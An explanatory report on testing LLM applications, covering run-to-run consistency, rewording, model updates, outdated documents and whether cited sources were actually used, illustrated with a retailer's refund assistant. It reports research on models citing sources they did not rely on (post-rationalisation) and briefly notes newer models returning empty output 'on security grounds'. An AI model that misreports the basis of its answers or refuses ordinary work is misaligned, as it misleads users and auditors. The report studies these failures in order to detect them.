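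Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The airline part of *τ-bench* simulates a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The study kept only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

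The team ran every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. It also made three kinds of change to the tasks:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways that were supposed to keep its meaning, with the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- The test software made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, imitating timeouts, server errors and the like.
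- The software renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

Finally, the team asked each agent how confident it was in its result and had a language model look for violations such as wrong refunds.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order. Their use of tokens and computing also varied widely between identical runs, especially on GAIA. This variation makes both results and costs hard for a deployer to predict.

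Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, which the team attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the questions got harder, probably because they failed the hardest ones every time.

The agents coped well with failed tool calls and changed formats, with many scores close to the maximum. But the test of failed calls was fairly mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of all calls would leave the agent with a failure to handle. The scores shouldn't be expected to hold in a longer outage, such as a retailer's order database going down for an hour.

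The agents' confidence was a less useful guide. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a retailer would want to know which refunds to check, which requires confidence to be lower on the tasks that fail. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence identified failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Violations became rarer in recent models, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

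The team averages consistency, robustness to changes and predictability into one score, and reports safety separately so that the average does not hide rare but serious harm. Over 24 months of model releases, the combined score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both. The team suggests that the airline tasks leave less room for variation because the agent has few tools and a clear goal. If so, a retailer can improve consistency by narrowing what its assistant may do, without waiting for a better model.

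The study used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of office work, and only 26 airline tasks. It tested a single agent design on each benchmark, and another design might have given different results. Users cannot set the temperature of the models that reason before they answer, so the team ran those models at their default settings. Part of their variation may therefore be deliberate randomness, which makes them hard to compare with the other models. An earlier preprint also misstated the calculation of outcome consistency, so consistency figures quoted from it may be unreliable.

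More recent models seem to have similar problems. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) tested 12 models over 53,100 runs and found inconsistency between runs. Even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Rewording separated the models more clearly than the other two kinds of change in the Princeton study. When the instructions became informal, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a GAIA agent may start a completely different web search and build on the mistake at every later step.

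Surprisingly, systems handle a server error better than a casual phrase. This is a problem for customer service because customers' wording varies far more than the format of the order database. One customer will write that the machine "leaks" and another that "theres water all over the counter every time i use it". If the first gets a refund and the second gets cleaning tips, the retailer has treated the same case in two ways, and a test that only repeats a single message would not detect the inconsistency.

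Rewording tests are hard to get right because a reworded request may not mean quite the same as the original. One of the study's original instructions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A variation asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. In an airline example, the original customer "would like to depart after 11 AM", but one rewritten customer wants "nothing before 11 AM please". An agent that offers only the first customer a cheap flight at 10.30 may have understood both perfectly. Testers should have a person read the variations before they attribute a change in the answer to the model.

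The score can also hide changes, as the steady total did in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. The score is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so new failures and new successes cancel out. The retailer would learn more by comparing the decisions case by case.

### Model size or serving setup

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) of IBM tested how consistently five models repeated their output on three tasks in finance. The models answered questions from the annual reports of three large US banks, wrote short client messages in a fixed format, and turned questions into SQL database queries. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for a total of 480 runs. They counted two outputs as the same only if the text was identical.

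At a temperature of zero, the two smallest models, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave identical output in 100% of runs on every task. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, managed only 12.5%, or two runs in 16. The two models in between were fully consistent in SQL but less so on the bank reports:

| Model | Bank reports, temperature 0 | Bank reports, temperature 0.2 | SQL, temperature 0 | SQL, temperature 0.2 |
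|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 31% |

Model size alone does not make repeatable output impossible. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B once it had fixed the order of the arithmetic. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that the inconsistency is "an emergent property of model architecture" at large sizes, and that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, but this claim is stronger than the evidence supports. In one passage, their paper attributes the inconsistency of 120-billion-parameter models to "batch effects", which are caused by the server rather than the model's architecture.

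The serving setup does not fully explain the differences between models either. Granite and GPT-OSS-120B both ran on IBM's cloud service, and only one of them gave varying answers. However, models on the same service may run with different software settings and amounts of traffic, and the study did not hold these constant. Qwen ran on a local machine, away from other customers, and gave identical answers even when it received up to 16 requests at once. But if the local software queued those requests instead of batching them, this would not have tested batch effects.

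Model size and setup may also interact. Larger models can have more plausible ways to continue a sentence, which makes close scores between tokens more common, and rounding has more chances to change a token in a long output. This would fit the good results for SQL, where outputs are short and the grammar is strict. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to run all five models on the same hardware, first with standard arithmetic and then with batch-invariant arithmetic. If GPT-OSS-120B still gave only two identical answers in 16, something other than batching would be the cause.

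The sample was also small. With 16 identical outputs in 16 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 81% to 100%, so the models that scored 100% might vary in nearly one run in five. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of runs differ, a bank would need about 300 runs, all with identical outputs.

The paper's advice on document search is more convincing. In their earlier tests, Khatchadourian and Franco found that a temperature of zero was not enough to make answers consistent, partly because the search system returned passages in varying order. They fixed this by sorting the passages by relevance, then by report section and passage identification number. The retailer can do the same with its policy document even if it has no access to the model. It should do this before any consistency test, or it may blame the model for inconsistent answers caused by changes in the input.

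The paper also measures "factual drift", which ignores wording and counts a difference only if the cited documents change or a number moves by more than 5%. This is closer to what a bank's auditors need. For the retailer, though, 5% would be too loose, because a refund of €230 on a €240 machine would not count as a difference.

### Easy questions, answered every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether consistency is still a problem when models can answer nearly everything correctly. Their paper, *Humanity's First Exam*, uses 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the non-steaming coffee mugs at the front of a picture. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The researchers gave them to 18 models and measured how often each model could answer correctly across repeated tries and across the versions in a family.

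The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. When the researchers required consistent success, their average score fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Much of the drop for the best models is simple arithmetic. A model that succeeds 97% of the time on a single try will succeed on four independent tries in a row only 89% of the time, even if it has no special weakness for repetition. The failures still matter in practice, because an assistant that handles thousands of requests a day will fail on about 3% of them.

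These figures do not show how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the models. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to a person. The test is better evidence that a model can be highly accurate without being dependably so. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. The retailer should therefore be more careful if it lets the assistant judge from a customer's photograph whether a machine is leaking.

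### When variation matters

Some variation is harmless, and some is useful. An employee who asks an assistant for ten names for a new coffee blend does not want the same ten that her colleague got yesterday. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that organisations leave out any measure that conflicts with the purpose of the application. They add that an agent with several ways of solving a problem may cope better when one of them is blocked. They also distinguish tools that help a person from tools that act alone. A programmer who reads every suggestion can reject a bad one, but nobody checks the decisions of an unattended refund agent.

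The objection is much weaker for decisions about people. Developers who set the temperature to zero have asked for no variety, and any variation that remains depends on accidents such as server traffic. This variation can affect accuracy as well as style. Khatchadourian and Franco cite work by Baldwin and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs at temperature zero. A shopper refused credit because other people were using the server at the same moment has a fair complaint, even if the lender's overall error rate is very low.

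Another objection is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured "repeatability, not correctness", which is a serious gap in a paper that recommends particular models for banks. A small model that misreads a table the same way in all 16 runs would get their highest rating. A repeated error is easier to fix, because a tester who finds it can reproduce it and confirm that the fix worked. But until someone finds it, it affects every customer in the same position, while an intermittent error affects only some of them.

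The difference matters for one popular remedy, running the model several times and taking the majority decision. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend a version of this for high-stakes decisions. If the runs are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the majority of three will be right about 97% of the time. On a difficult case where each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time. Voting makes the output more consistent in both cases, but it makes errors more likely in the difficult case and roughly triples the cost.

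Using a second agent to check the first has a related weakness. If the assistant wrongly approves 10% of refunds and the checker misses one wrong approval in ten, multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% will get through. Pan and colleagues warn against this calculation because, in recent experiments, agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same cases. If both agents misinterpret the same clause of the returns policy, the checker will approve most of the resulting mistakes. Pan and colleagues would also count a system as successful if it detects that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to a person. A test that records only "refund" or "no refund" would treat a referral as a failure, so the retailer should record it as a separate outcome.

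## Comparisons of versions before and after an update

An assistant should keep giving the same answer only while that answer is still correct. When the retailer changes its policy, a new law takes effect or someone finds an error, the answer should change, and a test that rewards identical output would count the correction as a fault. To judge an update, testers therefore need to know which answers should have changed as well as which ones did.

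### A shorter returns window

Suppose the retailer cuts its returns window for faulty goods from 30 days after delivery to 14. The new limit applies to anything bought on or after 1 March, and earlier purchases keep the old one. The retailer's test questions then fall into three groups:

- **The answer must change.** A shopper asks how long she will have to return a machine that she buys today. The right answer goes from 30 days to 14.
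- **The answer must not change.** An employee still has to approve a €240 refund, and the assistant still has to check the customer's identity.
- **The answer depends on the purchase date.** Two customers write on 20 March about leaking machines that arrived on 2 March, 18 days earlier. The one who ordered on 27 February gets a refund, and the one who ordered on 1 March does not.

The two policies differ only for complaints made between 15 and 30 days after delivery. Both allow a refund for a complaint on day 10 and rule one out on day 40, so an assistant that had never received the new document would pass a test made up only of such cases.

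If the application still gives everyone 30 days, the retailer pays refunds that it does not owe. If it gives everyone 14 days, customers who bought under the old terms can be denied refunds they are owed. Code that compares the dates can avoid both errors with one extra condition. But the model still writes the replies, and it may tell a customer that the limit is 30 days while the code refuses the refund on day 15.

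### Old knowledge against a new document

A model may have learned the retailer's old returns page in training, or just that many shops allow 30 days. The application supplies the new policy as text, and the model has to use that text instead of what it learned. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested whether models do this, using 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as footballers' clubs, company results and drug labels.

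In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken the job five months earlier. With its own search tool, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page, 54% of the time.

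The researchers then gave seven model configurations the same fixed search results. Answers were out of date in 6.4% of cases when the model opened no page, and in 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. This gap does not prove that reading would have helped, since models may open pages more often for some kinds of question. A direct trial on 50 claims about sport provides better evidence. Gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times in 50 when it had to find the right page among the results, and never when the researchers put the page into the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, errors fell from 11 in 47 to 1 in 50, but for the smaller qwen3-8b they only halved, from 16 in 49 to 8.

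To study the remaining errors, Walters and colleagues estimated which answer was more likely at each layer of three of the models. In two of them, the new club was more likely than the old one in some earlier layers, but less likely in the final layers. The document had affected the calculation, but not enough to change the answer. Larger systems also have trouble using the text they retrieve. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 with web search answered 70.1% of questions correctly, and that the main bottleneck for the leading systems was reasoning about the retrieved text, not finding it.

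The retailer's application should therefore insert the policy into the prompt before the assistant's first reply, rather than rely on the model to open it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence that contradicted a known fact, such as the director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the new claim 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. These figures fell to 85% and 84% when the model had already given its own answer in the conversation. An assistant that says "30 days" from memory in its first message may keep giving that answer after the policy is inserted.

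When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it almost every time. But the sentences in this experiment were false, so the result is evidence of obedience rather than good judgement. Such obedience is harmful when the document is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 questions about medicine, law, software and platform rules whose correct answers had reversed, and gave models genuine documents that supported the old answers. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without a document, but a single outdated document made it get 74 of them wrong.

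Ahmed and colleagues also varied the instruction. With no guidance on how to treat the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model changed 37%. When the models were told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The instruction that helps an assistant use the new returns policy will also make it use last year's policy if the search finds that one instead.

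### Finding the version that applies

Ordinary document search is bad at telling versions apart because it usually ranks passages by similarity of meaning, and two versions of a returns policy may differ by a single number. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-5.4-mini on questions about 355 dated versions of five UK acts of Parliament. It answered 24.5% correctly with ordinary retrieval and 74.8% with a system that first worked out which version the question concerned.

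The remedy can be simple. On a second set of questions, about software manuals, the same model scored 40.5% with ordinary retrieval, 85.5% with a plain filter on document and version number, and 94.4% with the full system. The full system's additional gain came mostly from questions about when something had changed, which a shopper will seldom ask.

Giving the model both versions and letting it choose is riskier. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the retrieved text for 74 questions always included both the old statement and the latest one. When the text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, the model answered a net ten fewer of these questions correctly, even though both statements were already in the shorter text.

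A filter that always selects the newest version would select the wrong one for the customer who ordered on 27 February. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) studies the same problem in law with 312 questions on German statutes. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies the present law will overstate what the auditor owes. In another, a tenant e-mails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid only because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January that year.

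The researchers compared models with no documents, with web search, and with a search limited to the statutes in force on the date of the events. These are the shares of questions that turned on a single provision for which the model reached a fully correct outcome:

| Model | Law that applies | No documents | Web search | Date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
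| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changed after training | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would do about as well as most of the models did without documents. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of outcomes right without documents, but its reasoning never received full marks. Even with the filter, its reasoning received full marks on only about half of the questions. Web search did worse on older events than on recent ones, which Prior and colleagues attribute to search engines favouring current text.

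Their filter took the date from the wording of the question. The retailer can't rely on this, because a customer may write "I got it a few weeks ago". It can instead filter by the purchase date in the order record.

The wording of the policy document matters too. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same historical document with a question dated either before or after the rule lapsed. Given only the dates, the models seldom changed their answers. When the prompt explicitly included the point at which the rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. For an old policy, "Applies to purchases made before 1 March" is therefore a much better line than "Version of 5 January".

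### Losses inside a better average

The retailer may also replace the model while its policy stays the same. Suppose it tests both models on 1,000 past cases. The old model gets 850 right and the new one 900:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| **Old model wrong** | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 30 cases that went from right to wrong are negative flips. The average does not reveal them, because an update with 50 gains and no losses, or one with 130 gains and 80 losses, would also raise the score from 850 to 900.

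The 30 losses can be more serious than they look. Employees may have stopped checking cases of that kind because the old model handled them well. The losses may also have a common cause, such as misreading the purchase date, in which case nearly every customer in that position will get a wrong decision.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in real updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of their results were:

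| Update | Test | Right before | Of these, wrong after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 999 | 274 (27%) | +8.2 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 951 | 277 (29%) | −0.6 points |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,075 | 45 (4%) | +9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Short programs (MBPP) | 296 | 40 (14%) | +2.8 points |

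The Llama update changed the average score by less than a point, yet more than a quarter of the old model's correct answers became wrong. The risk for a well-chosen application is probably smaller than these multiple-choice figures suggest. The models had to answer without reasoning first and got only about a third of the questions right, so many of the "correct" answers may have been lucky guesses. In school mathematics, where Qwen2 was right most of the time, far fewer correct answers became wrong after the update.

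Some flips may come from variation between runs rather than the update. The retailer can estimate how many by running the old model twice. If 10 of its correct answers become wrong on the second run, perhaps a third of the 30 losses come from the same variation.

Sheng and Lu mainly studied whether software could predict negative flips, so that an application could send risky requests to a person or back to the old model. They tried the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions disagreed, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. On the multiple-choice test, ranking questions by the new model's confidence placed a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time when only questions the old model had answered correctly were included. A live application does not know which questions those are, and without that restriction the figure fell to between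 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance.

The researchers also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three trials, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three programming tasks. In the other two, the signal that compared the versions repaired about 30% of the flips but did not raise overall accuracy, because the old model failed some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. The researchers chose the signals after seeing the results, so a retailer should expect weaker results. Most of the signals also require access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of hosted models do not usually give.

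### Changes in form and changes without notice

An update can break an application even when the model's answers are as good as before. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Code for logging in and for database queries remained stable. Most of the problems involved JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and several newer models returned empty JSON on security grounds where Haiku 3.5 had filled it in. If the retailer's new model wrapped its refund requests in an extra layer, the refund tool might reject them all, even though each refund decision was right.

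In the same study, a database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all its tests one day, but the next day the model's answer to the same prompt failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. The evidence is weak because it concerns one function and they ran each prompt only three to five times. They also worked by hand through the public website, which shows no exact version number and offers no control over randomness. Variation between runs could explain the overnight change just as well, since identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

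There is better evidence that a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4, including routing errors in up to 16% of requests. They also cite *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which first drew wide attention to behavioural drift. It found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Those models are long out of date, and the measure counted stray text around the code as a failure even when the code itself worked.

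Updates can also change how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about obscure facts. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version gave wrong answers to 98% to 99%, while the small GPT-5 models gave wrong answers to 3% to 4% and declined the rest. A retailer that switched from GPT-4.1 to a small GPT-5 model would see fewer invented answers but might need more employees to take over conversations.

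Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic that would reveal this last kind of change. It classifies what the system did with each request, for example answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. It then compares the two versions:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests with a different outcome under the new version}}{\text{all requests tested}}$$

If 40 of 1,000 requests have a different outcome, $D$ is 0.04. $D$ doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, and it misses any change within a category. If the assistant used to say "30 days" and now says "14 days", both count as answers and $D$ does not change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. They propose the statistic as part of a conceptual framework and have not tested it.

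The statistic is more useful when the retailer calculates it separately for each group of test questions, because a single figure would mix the required changes with the unwanted ones. It should be close to 0 for cases that the new policy does not affect. For complaints made between day 15 and day 30 about goods bought since 1 March, it should be close to 1, because every refund should have become a refusal.

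### From a pinned version to a full release

The usual way to prevent surprises is to pin the model, which means requesting one dated version instead of the newest. Pinning stops planned replacements, but not faults in the provider's servers like the ones that affected Sonnet 4. It also doesn't cover the prompts, retrieval software and documents, which *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists as further sources of instability. The retailer should therefore give each of these a version number and change one at a time. If it replaces the model on 1 March, the day the new policy starts, it will struggle to tell which change caused a wrong refusal.

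Before any change, the retailer runs a regression set, which contains past cases and the decisions it expects for them. The set should include all three groups of questions and enough complaints from days 15 to 30. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate pass mark for each kind of risk and blocking the update if any one is missed. The retailer might tolerate a few clumsy replies but no unapproved refund above €200.

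Pass marks need to be based on enough test cases, and Chishti and colleagues admit that they set their pass marks by intuition. A fixed set of test cases also becomes outdated as customers ask new questions, so Abbas and colleagues suggest adding new cases at each update.

The next step is to run both versions in parallel. The old one continues to serve customers while the new one receives copies of their messages, with its refund tool disconnected. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance. If every decision is either a refund or a refusal, the two models in the earlier example disagree in 110 of the 1,000 cases, the 80 gains and 30 losses. Employees can find every flip by reading those 110 conversations, but they will not find the 70 cases that both models get wrong.

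Parallel running can't show how customers respond to the new version, because they never see its replies. The retailer can learn this from a staged release, in which perhaps 5% of customers use the new version at first, then 25%, then everyone. During the release, two people with the same complaint may get different decisions because they are on different versions. Assigning each customer to one version at least prevents the assistant from contradicting itself within a case. A policy change shouldn't be staged, since the new terms apply to everyone from the same date.

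If errors appear, the retailer rolls back to the old model but must keep the new policy document in place, or the rollback will also restore the 30-day window. Rolling back does not correct decisions already made, so the retailer also has to find the customers whom the new version wrongly refused. It can do this only if its logs record which version handled each case.

### When the provider retires a version

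Customers can use a pinned version only as long as the provider offers it. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that cloud providers update and withdraw models on timetables their customers do not control. It concludes that regression tests must run continuously, not only when the customer plans a release.

The notice period determines how much protection pinning gives. If the provider gives eight weeks' notice and the retailer needs six to test a replacement, the retailer has two weeks to fix whatever problems it finds. After the withdrawal date it can no longer roll back, even if the new model performs badly. A retailer that has skipped several releases also faces all their changes at once. It would do better to test each new version as it appears, even without adopting it.

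A forced change of model might also bring an older credit assistant under the EU's high-risk rules. The retailer could avoid forced retirement by running an openly available model on its own machines, but it would then have to pay for the hardware and maintain the system. The model's knowledge would also become outdated, so the application would depend increasingly on being supplied with the right documents.

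## Experiments on whether cited sources were used

A model given the right document may not use it. Customers and auditors often judge whether it did by the citation, such as a link to clause 4 of the returns policy after "you have 30 days". The link shows which document the application attached to the sentence, but it takes an experiment to find out whether that document helped produce the sentence.

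### How an application produces citations

In the simplest design, the model writes the citations along with the answer. The application numbers the retrieved passages and prompts the model to end each sentence with the number of its source. The model generates a marker such as "[4]" in the same way as any other text. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) contrasts this design with systems that draft the answer first and add or check citations in a separate step.

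A system that adds citations after the model has answered may search for documents that fit the finished text. A document first fetched at that point cannot have influenced the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call such citations unfaithful by design in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of methods using external documents fetch them before the model writes, and 18% afterwards.

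An application can also have a second model judge whether each passage supports each sentence. *VeriCite* (2025) runs such a check before it composes the final answer. When the researchers removed the check, the answers stayed about as accurate, but the citations became less reliable.

Ordinary code can guarantee that a cited document exists and was in the model's input by rejecting any citation number that does not correspond to such a document. Matching sentences to documents makes it more likely that the cited document supports the sentence, but only to the extent that the matching is accurate. Neither method can guarantee that the document influenced the answer when the model writes the answer itself.

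### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document had a causal part in producing it. Suppose that clause 4 of the retailer's policy still allows 30 days for faulty goods, and that a customer asks how long she has. Four things can happen:

| | The cited clause influenced the answer | The cited clause had no influence |
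|---|---|---|
| **The clause supports the answer** | The model takes "30 days" from clause 4 and cites clause 4. | The model answers from memory and cites clause 4 because it fits. |
| **The clause does not support the answer** | The model takes "30 days" from clause 7, which covers unwanted gifts, and cites clause 7. | The model answers from memory and cites clause 9, which merely mentions espresso machines. |

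Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for answering first and then attaching a source that seems to fit. Their formal definition of a faithful citation also requires the document to support the statement, so the misused clause 7 would not count as faithful.

The customer sees the same sentence and the same link whether the model used clause 4 or its memory. The difference appears only when the clause changes and a model that relied on memory still answers 30. Researchers test citations in much the same way, by changing the documents and checking whether the answer and its citations change.

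### Removing or replacing a document

The system in *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) answers a question from ten documents, then removes one document at a time, answering again each time and scoring how much the wording and citations change. It labels a cited document with little effect a "hallucinated citation" and an uncited document with a larger effect "uncited influential".

In the worked example, a model with 3 billion parameters correctly said that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Removing one of the cited documents hardly changed the output, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed it more. The count of seven is weak evidence, though, because the system normally sets the threshold for "influential" at the median score for that question, so about half the documents will pass it however small their effects are.

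Removal tests can also fail to detect real influence, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the document. If a help page repeats the 30-day limit, deleting clause 4 may not change the answer, even though the model originally used that clause. The model may also recall the limit from its training data.

Experiments that remove a cited document to see whether the answer changes need a control, because answers can change even when the input does not. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 regenerate 120 answers from identical input, and its decision whether to cite a particular document changed in 15% of them. Testers should rerun the unchanged prompt several times, and should also remove an irrelevant document of similar length to measure the effect of shortening the prompt.

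Where a tester can see the model's probabilities, small effects become measurable. *SelfCite* (2025) scores a citation by adding two quantities: how much less likely the sentence becomes without the cited text, and how likely it remains with the cited text alone. If $r$ is the sentence, $C$ all the supplied text and $E$ the cited part, the sum simplifies to

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

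Suppose the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.90 with clause 4 alone and 0.80 with everything except clause 4. The score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, is only 0.12. For an unusual limit of 37 days, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.01, which gives 4.5. The low score for "30 days" shows that the model could have answered without clause 4, but it may still have used the clause.

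Replacing a document avoids the problem of a shorter prompt. The tester can swap clause 4 for a passage of the same length on another subject, or for one that presents the same facts in a different form. Selvam and Ghosh tested a change of form with 113 web pages. A version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer than one in continuous prose, although the total number of citations did not rise. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not be the only cause. Either way, the number of times an answer cites a source does not reliably show how much the answer depends on it.

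### Altering a fact in the document

A more direct test is to change the fact in the retrieved passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a date or number that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. They counted the answer as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value.

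A 7-billion-parameter model was given passages edited to say that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866. It still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the edited passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model repeated that date, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd.

Among Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. For Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, it was 15.7%. All the models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to at least 89% of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers.

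These rates depend on the size of the change. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore counts some sensible refusals to repeat an impossible date as unfaithfulness. The 14-billion-parameter model often reported the false value and added that the source looked wrong.

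The altered value must also replace the original everywhere. The researchers at first left passage titles unedited, so the model could read the true date there, and the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 18.7% instead of 8.2%. A retailer running this test should change "30 days" to a plausible value such as "28 days" in the policy, help pages and standing instructions. It should exclude questions in which the customer mentions the number, and rerun the test with the original documents as a control.

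Abbas and colleagues also tested whether software that checks if a cited passage supports an answer could identify the answers that came from memory. It did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then chooses a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument for ordinary documents, but their experiment doesn't test it, because the edited passages no longer agreed with the answers. None of the 7-billion model's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the value it gave. The checkers failed to detect that the numbers differed. A few lines of code that compare the number in the answer with the number in the cited clause would probably do better.

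Their own detector compares the model's probabilities with and without the documents. At best, 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. If missing a bad citation is $c$ times as bad as questioning a sound one, flagging is worthwhile only when more than $1/(1+c)$ of the flags are right. This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 25% when a miss is three times as bad. The detector's main weakness is that it measures what the model had learned, not whether it answered from memory. The 7-billion-parameter model could state 220 facts without any documents, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

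### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested the citations, rather than the answers, of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer with citations. They copied a few words from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked the same question again. When the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

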